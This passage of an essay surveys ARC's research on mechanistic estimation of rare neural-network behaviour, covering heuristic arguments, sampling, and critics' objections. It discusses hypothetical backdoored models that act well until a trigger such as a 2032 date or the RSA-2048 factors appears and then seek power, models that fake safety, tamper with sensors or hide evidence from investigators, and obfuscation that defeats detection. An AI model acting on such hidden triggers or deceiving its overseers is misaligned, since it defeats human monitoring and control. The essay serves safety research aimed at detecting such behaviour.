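average squared error before = average squared error after + average squared change in the estimate.

For A + B + C, this is 3 = 2 + 1. A further argument can still make a self-accurate estimator's estimate worse in a particular case, but never on average. Cherry-picking isn't possible here because an argument is now a calculation that the estimator runs on every problem, whatever the result.

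### The difficulty of combining arguments

The problem arises when an estimator has to combine several arguments. Linear regression finds the weighted sum of the separate estimates with the smallest average squared error, and it would always produce a self-accurate result. But to calculate the weights, we need to know how the estimates are correlated over the whole distribution.

Christiano and colleagues studied this for the average product of n Gaussian variables with mean zero. The correct value is a sum with one term for every way of dividing the variables into pairs, and each term is the product of the pairs' covariances. There are three terms for four variables and about 655 million for twenty. An argument can show the total of some of these terms.

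If two arguments cover completely different terms, we should add their totals. If they cover exactly the same terms, adding would count everything twice, so each total should have a weight of 1/2. In the test distribution, where the covariances are independent random numbers, the right weights depend on how many terms the arguments share. Counting the shared terms is #P-hard, because for any logical formula of a standard type, Christiano and colleagues can construct two arguments that share as many terms as the formula has solutions.

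This rules out a fast exact method that uses weighted sums, unless #P-hard problems are easier than researchers believe. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that no other fast method would be accurate either. They also found a way to approximate the weights that is fast if the arguments don't overlap too much, but they don't know whether a fast approximation exists in general.

In their second case, the permanent of a matrix, the weights are available but can lead to absurd answers. The matrix with rows (100, 1) and (1, 1) has a permanent of 100 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 101. Estimates based on the sums of the rows and on the sums of the columns both give 101, and an estimate based on the sum of all the entries gives about 1,326. For 2 × 2 matrices whose entries are independent standard Gaussians, linear regression gives the formula

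0.8 × (row estimate + column estimate) − 0.4 × (estimate from all entries).

For this matrix, the formula gives about −369, although a matrix of positive numbers can't have a negative permanent. The formula is the best weighted sum on average over the distribution, but only one in sixteen of those matrices has all positive entries.

We could instead multiply the row and column estimates and divide by the estimate from all the entries, as with the Hamiltonian cycles. This gives 7.7, which is positive but much too small. Christiano and colleagues consider this a natural way to combine the estimates when the entries are positive, but it isn't accurate in their sense.

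After these two cases, they concluded that accuracy was unlikely to work as a formal version of their principle and left open whether any other version would. ARC's 2025 test avoids the problem of combining arguments because each network needs only one explanation. But the test still averages the squared error over contexts, so an estimator could pass even if it occasionally returned an impossible answer, such as a negative probability.

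## Does an accurate estimate have to come from the network's structure?

An estimator can pass the numerical part of ARC's test by sampling, so ARC also requires the estimate to be mechanistic. Loosely, this means deducing the estimate from the structure of the computation instead of inferring it from examples of the output. The 2022 paper used "heuristic" for this, and ARC switched because it thinks "mechanistic" conveys the goal slightly better.

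### What sampling leaves out

Suppose we run a circuit on 1,000 random inputs and it outputs 1 every time. Christiano and colleagues accept that these runs are much more convincing than a heuristic argument that the average output is close to 1, because a heuristic argument can always leave something out. They still want the argument, because the runs are good evidence that something about the circuit makes it output 1 but don't show what it is.

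Christiano and colleagues can't define this difference, but they illustrate it with proofs. A proof that the circuit always outputs 1 shows which of its properties are responsible, so we can tell how to change the circuit without changing the result. We also have to understand the circuit to find the proof, whereas sampling works just as well on an *obfuscated* circuit, one rewritten to hide how it works. Many cryptographers believe that a circuit can be obfuscated so well that nobody could quickly tell whether it always outputs 1 or outputs 0 on a single hidden input. A proof that it always outputs 1 would rule out the hidden input, so nobody should be able to find one quickly.

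A neural network's weights could be just as unintelligible. Sampling would still give the network's average output, but analysing the finished weights would be hopeless. ARC plans to avoid this problem by watching the training process and recording structure as it appears.

Hilton gives a practical reason not to rely on samples alone. He imagines a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032, and then does something completely different. Testers could change the dates on the newspaper articles they show it, but an intelligent model might detect other details that don't fit 2032. An algorithm that examined the network might find three neurons that trigger the bad behaviour if they all fire together, even if nobody had found an input that makes them do so.

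This is a good argument against relying on samples when an event is rare or the inputs will change, but a weaker one against using them to estimate an ordinary average over a stated distribution. The weights stay the same while we draw the inputs, so a large random sample can give a badly wrong average only through bad luck, as long as the average doesn't depend on very rare outputs. ARC agrees that random samples are very likely to be representative.

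### Forbidding randomness

Christiano and colleagues explain why we can't define "mechanistic" by forbidding randomness, even though sampling involves chance and proofs don't. We can take a complicated function f whose values look random, and average the circuit's outputs on f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on. This involves no chance, and researchers strongly believe that for some choices of f the average would approach the correct value for every circuit. But we would learn no more about how the circuit works than we would by averaging over random inputs.

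In 2025, ARC suggested asking whether a method avoids both random and pseudorandom sampling, but called this a rule of thumb that isn't entirely correct. It is sometimes too strict, because a mechanistic method can use randomness to decide which parts of a computation to examine.

### Reasoning forwards and backwards

Christiano and colleagues also compare the distinction to reasoning in a *causal model*, which orders variables and gives the probability of each one given those before it. We can reason forwards from causes to effects, or backwards from an observed effect to its likely cause.

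For example, suppose there is a 1% chance that a circuit always outputs 1 and a 99% chance that its outputs are like coin flips. Reasoning forwards, the probability that it outputs 1 on a random input is

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505.

We then try ten inputs and get ten 1s. A circuit that always outputs 1 is certain to do this, but coin flips have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing it. Bayes' rule raises the probability that the circuit always outputs 1 from 1% to about 91%, so the probability that the next output is 1 becomes 0.956.

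In the comparison, facts about the circuit's structure follow from its definition, and its outputs on particular inputs follow from those facts. Sampling means working backwards from the outputs to infer that some fact must be responsible, without identifying which one. Deductive estimation works only forwards from the definition.

Christiano and colleagues expect realistic reasoning to go in both directions. They focus on the forward part because researchers have done less to formalise it and it seems more likely to follow simple general principles. They also need this restriction for their conjecture that every true mathematical statement has a heuristic argument for its plausibility. If examples counted as arguments, a long enough list of them would support any true statement about all whole numbers, and the conjecture would be trivial.

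The comparison doesn't provide a definition, because mathematical facts don't have a causal order as the variables in a causal model do. Two facts about a circuit may imply each other, and then it is unclear which is the cause.

### Never assume that unseen cases resemble seen ones

In 2026, a researcher at ARC described its usual definition as a rule against assuming that the behaviour we haven't seen is like the behaviour we have. The rule applies to parts of a network as well as the whole. If two neurons are correlated on 100 inputs, we can't assume they are correlated in general. We also can't get around the rule by calculating the distribution of an early layer's values from the weights, drawing 100 samples from it and relying on the correlations in those samples.

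An example from ARC shows how much difference this makes. Take a function whose input is n bits, and suppose a simple argument such as mean propagation gives its average as 0 but tells us nothing else about its structure. We try 100 inputs, and the function returns 1 every time. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator counts the 100 outputs it has seen and continues to presume that the others average 0, so its estimate is

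(100 × 1 + (2^n − 100) × 0) / 2^n = 100/2^n.

If n is 100, this is about 8 × 10^−29.

Each run affects the mechanistic estimate only because its output is one of the 2^n terms in the average, so it doesn't matter how the inputs were chosen. A hundred inputs picked to mislead us would change the estimate exactly as much as a hundred random ones, whereas a sampling estimate is reliable only if the inputs are representative.

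The earlier example of scoring numbers by their prime factors (the *Liouville function*) works the same way. Both methods add up the same scores, but sampling divides the total by the number of scores and the mechanistic method divides it by 2^30. If 45 of 100 numbers score +1 and 55 score −1, the total is −10, so the estimates are −0.1 and about −0.000000009, respectively. ARC allows the mechanistic method to choose its numbers at random or start from 1. The methods differ only in what they assume about the numbers they haven't scored.

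Which method is more accurate depends on whether the default estimate is right. The table gives typical errors for two functions with 2^30 possible inputs. One always returns 1, and the other returns +1 or −1 like independent coin flips, as we presume the Liouville function does. The default estimate is 0 for both.

| Inputs tried | Always 1: sampling | Always 1: mechanistic | Coin flips: sampling | Coin flips: mechanistic |
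|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.9999999 | 0.1 | 0.00003 |
| 1 million | 0 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.00003 |
| Half of them | 0 | 0.5 | 0.00003 | 0.00002 |

The researcher also describes the mechanistic approach more loosely, as breaking a frightening object into pieces that can't act together to cause harm. The pieces must be simple and "subjectively" uncorrelated, meaning that an intelligent gambler with limited computing power would see no connection between them. Checking that each neuron is harmless by itself isn't enough, because a harmful plan could depend on many neurons.

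The gambler's bets are a reasonable test for the Liouville function, since knowing its value for one number doesn't seem to help predict its value for another. But the researcher accepts that people can reasonably disagree about subjective correlations, and the 100-input example is a problem for him. A gambler who knew little about the function and had seen it return 1 a hundred times in a row would surely treat the outputs as correlated and bet on another 1.

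### When the better estimate is disqualified

Suppose the function in the 100-input example always returns 1. Sampling is then exactly right, and the mechanistic estimate is hardly better than 0. ARC still doesn't allow its estimator to return 1 until someone supplies an explanation. ARC believes a short explanation exists whenever a function always returns 1. For instance, the function might end with an OR gate that joins a value and its opposite. Given an explanation that includes this fact, the estimator can return 1 without trying any inputs.

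Without the explanation, neither method satisfies the matching sampling principle. The output never varies, so the principle allows no error, and 100/2^n fails. Sampling gets the right answer after a single run, but it fails because it gets that answer by running the network. We can compare both estimates with the correct value to see which is closer, but here a judgement about kinds of reasoning overrides that comparison.

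This doesn't mean anyone should believe the estimate of 100/2^n. Christiano and colleagues discuss a similar case in which mathematicians check one prime after another beyond some point and never find another twin. Eventually, they say, the examples would outweigh the heuristic argument, and we should stop expecting more twin primes. Christiano and colleagues would then want to know whether someone had overlooked an argument. They also acknowledge that heuristic arguments deserve attention partly because their predictions have often been good, which is a reason based on examples.

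### Would a mechanistic estimator do better in the end?

ARC's main reason for requiring an estimate to come from the network's structure is its hope that a mechanistic estimator will do much better than sampling on trained networks. A mechanistic estimator can improve when an explanation describes more of that structure, which ordinary sampling does not use.

ARC supports this with a principle from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Worse Than Random*. The principle is that if we know why a particular deterministic method is unusually bad, we should be able to use that knowledge to design a better deterministic method.

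The results so far don't test this hope, because Wu and colleagues beat sampling only on random networks.

Sampling can also use the network's structure, as importance sampling does when it concentrates on inputs likely to produce a rare output. When asked about this, Hilton said the strongest versions of ARC's conjecture require a mechanistic estimator to beat every sampling method, including importance sampling.

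This nearly follows from the principle itself. We can treat any improved sampling method that is right on average as a new computation whose input is the method's random draws. Its expected output is the same as the network's. If the principle holds for this computation, some mechanistic estimator takes about as long as one run of the method and has a squared error no greater than the method's variance. ARC uses a similar construction to treat the average of many runs as the output of one larger network. But the argument assumes the principle, which nobody has proved.

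If the aim is to beat sampling, ARC could instead set a stricter error limit and allow any method, as it does in its public contest. But a stricter limit wouldn't work in the general principle, because some computations leave little room to improve on sampling, so the principle still needs the word "mechanistic".

### Could other researchers apply the rule?

ARC's researchers trust their own judgement of what counts as mechanistic. Hilton describes their check as asking whether a method ever assumed that there were hidden reasons for what it saw, instead of finding them. This is easy to apply to many methods:

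| Method | Uses random draws? | Mechanistic? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | Yes | No |
| Sampling at pseudorandom inputs | No | No |
| Trying every input | No | Yes |
| Scoring some random inputs and keeping the default for the rest | Yes | Yes |
| Cumulant propagation | No | Yes |
| Sampling three independent conditions and multiplying their probabilities | Yes | No |
| Wu and Hilton's method of recombining the internal values from sampled runs | Yes | No |

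The first five answers follow from what ARC's researchers have written, and the last two seem to follow from the 2026 rule. Trying every input counts as mechanistic even though it doesn't use the network's structure. Christiano and colleagues accept it as a valid deductive argument but consider it a bad explanation, because it leaves us with 2^n separate coincidences.

The method in ARC's catastrophe example samples three conditions separately and multiplies their probabilities. Structure justifies the multiplication, but each probability still comes from samples. Wu and Hilton's method also uses the network's internals without being mechanistic. When an audience member asked Hilton what made it a "white-box" method, one that uses a model's internals, he replied that the division between white-box and black-box methods is a little arbitrary.

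Other cases are harder. Suppose x comes from a standard Gaussian and f(x) = x³ + 2x² + x + 3. The average of f is 5, because x³ and x average 0 and x² averages 1. We can get the same answer by averaging f(1) = 7 and f(−1) = 3. This shortcut is exact for every polynomial of degree 3 or lower. If we have proved that f is such a polynomial, we can deduce the estimate this way.

If we know nothing about f and treat it as a cubic by default, we draw a conclusion about every input from only two outputs, which seems to break the 2026 rule. But the same researcher at ARC lists "treat every function as a low-degree polynomial" among the assumptions that mechanistic estimates can use. The default can also be badly wrong. For f(x) = x⁴, the shortcut gives 1, but the correct average is 3.

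The method that did well in the contest using fixed, evenly spread directions raises a similar question. It isn't random, but it uses only the network's outputs in those directions and ignores how the network produces them. ARC would probably classify it as sampling, though someone who knew only the rule could argue for either answer.

Researchers outside ARC may also mean something different by "mechanistic". Another member of Hilton's audience thought that the word, as usually used in research on interpreting networks, involved tracing a path through a network's connected parts, and he asked how Hilton's use differed. Hilton wasn't sure, but said that some of ARC's methods involve no such path. He called defining the word a big part of the project, though he thought ARC might succeed without a definition.

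*Mechanistic Probability Estimation*, an informal note on ARC's work, takes "mechanistic" to mean "feels pretty different from sampling" and suggests deciding borderline cases by whether a method helps with ARC's other goals. Its author has since warned that the note contains major errors. Two people could easily disagree about what feels different. Judging a method by its usefulness would be more objective, but only if the goals can be measured.

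One commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* objected to ARC's ambition to build a universal theory and wanted ARC to test the assumptions behind such analyses. The reply called this probably the best critique of the agenda so far. In the three-condition example, testing the assumptions would mean checking whether the conditions are independent, which matters whether or not the final estimate counts as mechanistic.

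## What is the test worth where the correct value cannot be checked?

We can score an estimator only where we can find the correct value by other means, and in those cases we don't need the estimator. ARC wants to use it on large trained networks and very rare events, where we can't get a reference value. A good score on checkable cases is useful only if we have some reason to expect similar accuracy on uncheckable ones.

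### Three one-in-a-million conditions

In ARC's example, a catastrophe requires three one-in-a-million conditions. The probability of all three is 10^−18 if the conditions are independent and 10^−6 if they always occur together. Checking the smaller figure by sampling would take about 32 years at a billion runs per second, which is far faster than any large language model runs.

Measuring each condition separately gives one in a million either way. Checking all three on the same runs would expose the extreme case, in which 100 million runs would produce about 100 catastrophes. For an intermediate case, suppose one input in a billion contains a hidden trigger that makes all three conditions hold, and that they are otherwise independent. The trigger then accounts for only a thousandth of the times each condition holds, so the separate measurements hardly change.

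| How the conditions are related | Probability of each | Probability of all three | Catastrophes expected in 100 million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10^−6 | 10^−18 | 0.0000000001 |
| Trigger in one input per trillion | 10^−6 | 10^−12 | 0.0001 |
| Trigger in one input per billion | 10^−6 | 10^−9 | 0.1 |
| Always together | 10^−6 | 10^−6 | 100 |

If 100 million runs produce no catastrophe, we can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 3 × 10^−8. That rules out only the last row. We have to rely on the explanation to choose among the others.

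ARC's limit on the error doesn't help at any practical budget. Suppose the correct value is 10^−9 because of a trigger, but the explanation wrongly describes the conditions as independent. Its estimate of 10^−18 is practically zero, and an estimate of zero has a lower mean squared error than sampling until there are enough runs to expect about one occurrence. The wrong estimate therefore passes at every budget under a billion runs.

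Everyone accepts that a count over all the inputs would settle the question for the three conditions, but nobody can carry it out. Researchers on default reasoning had the opposite difficulty. Their standard was human judgement, which is always available. Elio and Pelletier could ask 80 students where they expected the second electric drill to be, but they couldn't make everyone accept the answers as correct.

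The logicians could recognize a wrong answer more easily. Hanks and McDermott could see that something had gone wrong as soon as they worked through the shooting story, because any reader finds it odd that the gun should unload itself. An estimate of 10^−18 that ought to be 10^−9 would not look odd to anyone. However, an estimator can build up a track record on questions with undisputed answers, and most theories of default reasoning had no such questions to be tested on.

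### Guarantees for random weights

A theorem can cover networks that nobody has tested. Wu and colleagues proved one that limits the average squared error over random weights, for sufficiently wide networks. If that average is at most ε², no more than one network in a hundred can have a squared error above 100ε².

But training searches for weights with particular properties instead of drawing them at random. It could easily end at one of the exceptions, or at weights so unusual that they contribute almost nothing to the average.

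The theorem also bounds the absolute error, and such a bound is of little use for tiny probabilities. Even if someone extended the theorem to catastrophe detectors, distinguishing 10^−18 from zero would require an ε of about 10^−18. The time allowed is proportional to n/ε² for a network of width n, so it would be about n × 10^36 operations. Wu and colleagues did far better than this in their experiments, and their advantage over sampling grew as the events became rarer. However, they could show this only for random networks and for probabilities large enough to check.

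### Scoring easier cases

We could also score an estimator on easier problems of the same kind. Wu and Hilton propose estimating the total probability of the inputs that make a model misbehave, instead of searching for such inputs one at a time and training on them. *Low probability estimation in language models*, ARC's introduction to their experiment, describes the experiment as a simple setting for comparing methods. Its rarest tokens had probabilities of about 10^−9, and its largest model had four layers. A developer who used the method that performed best there to estimate a probability of 10^−18 in a frontier model would be extrapolating a long way in both probability and model size.

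Suppose each of the three conditions means that some score exceeds a threshold. To check the estimator, we lower the thresholds until each condition holds for 1% of inputs. If the conditions are independent, all three now hold together with probability 10^−6, so 100 million runs should produce about 100 cases, give or take 10. An ordinary correlation that tripled the probability would produce about 300 cases, which we would notice immediately. But a trigger that makes all three conditions hold on one input per billion would add only 0.1 of a case. An estimator that missed the trigger would therefore pass this easier test and still be wrong by a factor of a billion at the original thresholds.

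Trusting an estimator because of its record means assuming that unseen cases resemble seen ones, an assumption ARC doesn't allow a mechanistic estimator to make. The two are compatible, since ARC's rule covers how to analyse a network, not why people should trust the analysis. But ARC made the rule because training may have shaped a network to mislead us, and the same danger arises if a developer trains a model to lower its estimated risk, as ARC intends. Training would then favour any weights for which the estimate is too low, whether or not the model is safe. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, raises this problem in a 2025 post also called *Low Probability Estimation*.

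### Writing the explanation during training

In the "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle, an algorithm outputs the explanation alongside training. This version deals with the gap between random and trained weights because its limit on the error applies on average over random seeds, and so covers the networks that the training algorithm produces.

The original principle is the special case in which the training and explaining algorithms both have unlimited computing time. The training algorithm can then find the worst possible weights, and the explaining algorithm can find the most helpful explanation. With realistic limits, ARC would accept an explaining algorithm that took as long as training. This would double the total computing time, which ARC considers a small burden for avoiding a catastrophe.

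Nobody has proved that such algorithms exist for any realistic network. Even a proof would leave some risk, because a good average over seeds still allows bad results on some of them, and a developer trains a frontier model only once.

The hidden trigger shows why ARC wants to watch training instead of studying weights that might be obfuscated. Suppose someone obfuscated two networks, one with the one-in-a-billion trigger and one without. If we can't tell them apart with 100 million runs, we can't do it with an equally quick study of the weights either. Someone who watched the trigger being added during training would know which network had it. ARC believes a method must monitor training to withstand a model that works against it.

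Matolcsi notes that a company might only be refining a model it first trained years earlier, when nobody was recording an explanation. As he understands ARC's position, this could make the plan unworkable, and the company might have to train a new model from scratch.

### Explanations that the estimator can't verify

ARC doesn't require the estimator to check explanations, partly because a solution to the "train and explain" problem would already guarantee accuracy. The other reason is the amount of computation that checking would take, which we can work out for weights that training selected for their unusually high average output.

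Suppose a network has 20 input bits and 1,000 bits of weights, and each setting of the weights produces a completely different random function with outputs of 0 and 1. For a typical setting, the average output is about 0.0005 away from 1/2. But there are 2^1000 settings, and the highest average among them is about 0.518. If training selects that setting, an estimator based only on the outputs looking random will give 1/2, an error of 0.018. Sampling is more accurate with more than about 760 runs.

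The estimator would have to run nearly all of the million or so inputs to compete without information about the selection, about 1,400 times as many runs. This factor grows in proportion to the number of bits in the weights, so it would be more than a trillion for a model with a trillion weights. A short note in the explanation that the average is 0.518 solves the problem, as long as the estimator uses that figure without checking it.

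This is a good reason not to demand verification in general, but it leaves us with little reason to trust an estimate we can't check. The estimator returns 10^−18 given an explanation that the three conditions are independent, and 10^−6 given an explanation that they always hold together. Our only reason to prefer one number to the other would be our confidence in the algorithm that wrote the explanation.

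ARC has suggested an approach that would let the estimator check the explanation. The explanation would be a shorter program that quickly reconstructs the network, and the estimator could verify this by running it. The estimation method would then only have to work for programs that cannot be compressed further. ARC hopes that any structure that could mislead an estimator also makes the network compressible. It is unclear whether an explaining algorithm could find the compressed version as fast as training produces the network.

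Michael Winer, an ARC researcher who described the organisation's agenda in 2026, illustrates the idea with AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed could reproduce the whole network. But running that program means repeating the training, so Winer suggests adding a series of longer programs that run faster. He admits this part of the agenda contains many "half-baked thoughts", because ARC doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial problem of identifying structure and using it in an estimate. He says continued failure to find good small examples would be "a huge red flag".

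### Is finding an explanation feasible?

*Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, an earlier account of ARC's plans, already described the difficulty of finding explanations as the natural candidate for the main technical risk. ARC hoped that an explanation would need no more parameters than the network, which for GPT-3 means 175 billion. Searching through possible explanations should then take no longer than the search that found the network.

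ARC itself pointed out a flaw in this argument, using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but the explanation for a regularity on the grid might be a particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC's answer for this case was that the pattern can only produce a noticeable regularity if it often arises by chance, so a search as large as the simulation should find it.

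ARC expected a precise definition of explanations to be useful even if finding them turned out to be infeasible in general, because other researchers would have an exact goal and a way to measure their progress towards it.

Matolcsi left ARC because he became sceptical that its plans would work. He gives the most ambitious version about a 0% chance of success and says his former colleagues usually gave it 10–20%. ARC recommends his posts to readers who want to understand the objections to its agenda.

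### Facts about the world

One of Matolcsi's objections begins with an example much like the three conditions. Suppose we discover that a model behaves catastrophically whenever a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and that each property occurs in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (2/10,000)³, or 8 × 10^−12. If they always occur together, it is 2 × 10^−4, which is 25 million times higher. He points out that the correct probability depends on how people write prompts, so even a perfect explanation of the network wouldn't contain it.

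ARC replied that its estimates only have to be as good as the information in the model. If the weights contain a correlation between unkindness and untruthfulness, the explanation should include it. If they don't, we can't hope to do better. Matolcsi finds this reasonable but thinks it means giving up on predicting everyday failures, because the weights probably contain no information about how often they will occur. He also says he still couldn't explain, after a year at ARC, what it means for a model to "know" a probability in this sense.

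Matolcsi's larger worry is about which facts an explanation may take for granted. GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of American history, so an explanation of the network has to accept the pattern as a fact about its training data. But if the explanation may also accept "the model behaves nicely when asked to" as a fact about the data, it will be useless for detecting a model that only pretends to be safe. He saw no principled way to decide which facts an explanation may accept.

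Christiano answered in 2026 that ARC had changed its view since Matolcsi wrote. It now intends to explain everything inside a purely computational system, and to take facts for granted only about data from an unknown source. If losing its queen makes a chess program 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent, ARC should be able to derive that figure more accurately than it could by playing a set of games. For real data, it would look for the simplest facts from which the network's performance follows. "Obama follows Barack" takes very few parameters to express, whereas "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself.

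This gives ARC a way to exclude the dangerous assumptions, but only if simplicity can be defined precisely enough. Christiano says ARC hasn't yet focused on this part of the problem.

Matolcsi also worried that a search for explanations might divide its effort badly. A model might use the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without containing any theory that connects them. A search that favoured deeper explanations might use all its effort rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity and never reach the parts of the model that matter for safety. Christiano replied that ARC no longer plans to divide the effort this way. Instead, the explanation should describe all the structure that training put into the weights, and the estimator should pick up more of the unstructured detail the longer it runs. He acknowledged that these changes make the agenda look much more ambitious.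 Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond in detail.

A model that uses a search engine or hires people raises a similar difficulty, because its success depends on things outside the network. Christiano proposes learning facts about the environment from data, aiming for at least those the model could have learned itself. He agrees that if a model builds another AI, nobody can be sure the new system is safe, and he doesn't claim that ARC's methods would guarantee its safety.

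### Questions that sampling could never answer

To show what useful estimates would require, Matolcsi asks for the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random English words, writes at least 100 words ending in "I want to kill you". He thinks a reliable estimate is clearly impossible because there are so many unlikely routes to that ending. ARC's usual reply is that the estimate doesn't have to be precise, only as good as the model's own information.

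Another of his examples, devised by Christiano, is a model that behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has been able to factorise, and then tries to seize power. Almost any input distribution we can write down gives the correct factors a negligible probability. The estimated risk would therefore also be negligible, and training the model to reduce it would have no effect.

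ARC hopes to solve this by allowing input distributions that nobody can sample from. We can define "a news article that contains the factors of RSA-2048" without knowing the factors, and the model has a definite average behaviour on such articles. We can't estimate that average by sampling, because we can't produce even one such article. ARC would be relying on its estimator where no number of model runs possible today could check it. Matolcsi says that ARC had acknowledged the problem but had not proposed a solution.

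Having a slow way to compute the right answer may not help much either. In his post *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi considers a fast, untrusted model and a slow, trusted one. The aim is to detect when they disagree without running the slow model. The fast model might be a chess network and the slow one an algorithm that examines every possible continuation of the game. The two often choose the same move, but Matolcsi can't imagine how to match the network's internal values with parts of an exhaustive search.

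He also doubts that ARC could distinguish deception from harmless novelty. Suppose an AI learns to guard a diamond without ever encountering tiny robots. If it later defeats a swarm of them, the diamond stays in place for an unusual reason, and an anomaly detector might raise the alarm. His colleagues agreed that false alarms would happen but expected fewer than he did.

As a remedy, ARC proposed testing what happens if we remove some of the AI's actions. If the AI has tampered with two cameras, removing half the tampering would make them show different things, whereas removing half of an honest defence would let the thief succeed. The test fails if the thief also tampers with cameras, because a partial defence would then leave the pictures inconsistent as well. ARC had no answer to that case, and Winer reports that the whole idea is now mostly on hold.

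### Hilton's intermediate goal

Hilton replied to Matolcsi that, in his personal opinion, the best argument for ARC's research didn't depend on the full plan. He would be satisfied with a formal framework for heuristic arguments that researchers could convincingly apply to neural networks. He expected such a framework to be useful for something, just as a complete understanding of a network by any other method would be. He agreed that the objections about facts learned from data, false alarms and estimates too small to distinguish from noise were serious.

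Matolcsi asked what the framework could be used for if nobody had solved the problem of facts learned from data. After discussing it with others, Hilton conceded that he could think of only one application, estimating the probability of a formally defined catastrophe on a formally defined distribution. He didn't find this application especially compelling, partly because the model would still have learned from real data. He still thought ARC should develop a notion of explanation first, because the remaining problems would then be more concrete, but he accepted that working on both at once was worthwhile.

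### Christiano's return to ARC

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026 and explained why in *Returning to ARC*. He describes the agenda as two bets: that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon. He considers the first very likely. For the second, he notes that mathematicians discover patterns by hand and have usually explained them by hand too, so he hopes that gradient descent, the procedure that trains networks, can also find explanations for what it produces. He puts the chance of this at less than 50-50.

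He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems surpass people broadly enough to make its work obsolete. These goals include finding explanations automatically, extending them to models trained on real data, and answering questions that sampling cannot answer but that should be easy for anyone who understood the model. For example, he would like to ask how likely an investigation of some incident would be to uncover something terrible. The estimate should jump when a model starts trying to take over, unless the model could hide the evidence from investigators too.

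Christiano plans to spend at least six months mainly on this research. He thinks that if it is going to fail, there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. In a discussion of his post, he said that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks and that explaining the small trained networks in AlgZoo would be a huge milestone. ARC can check any estimate of these networks' average output by running them.
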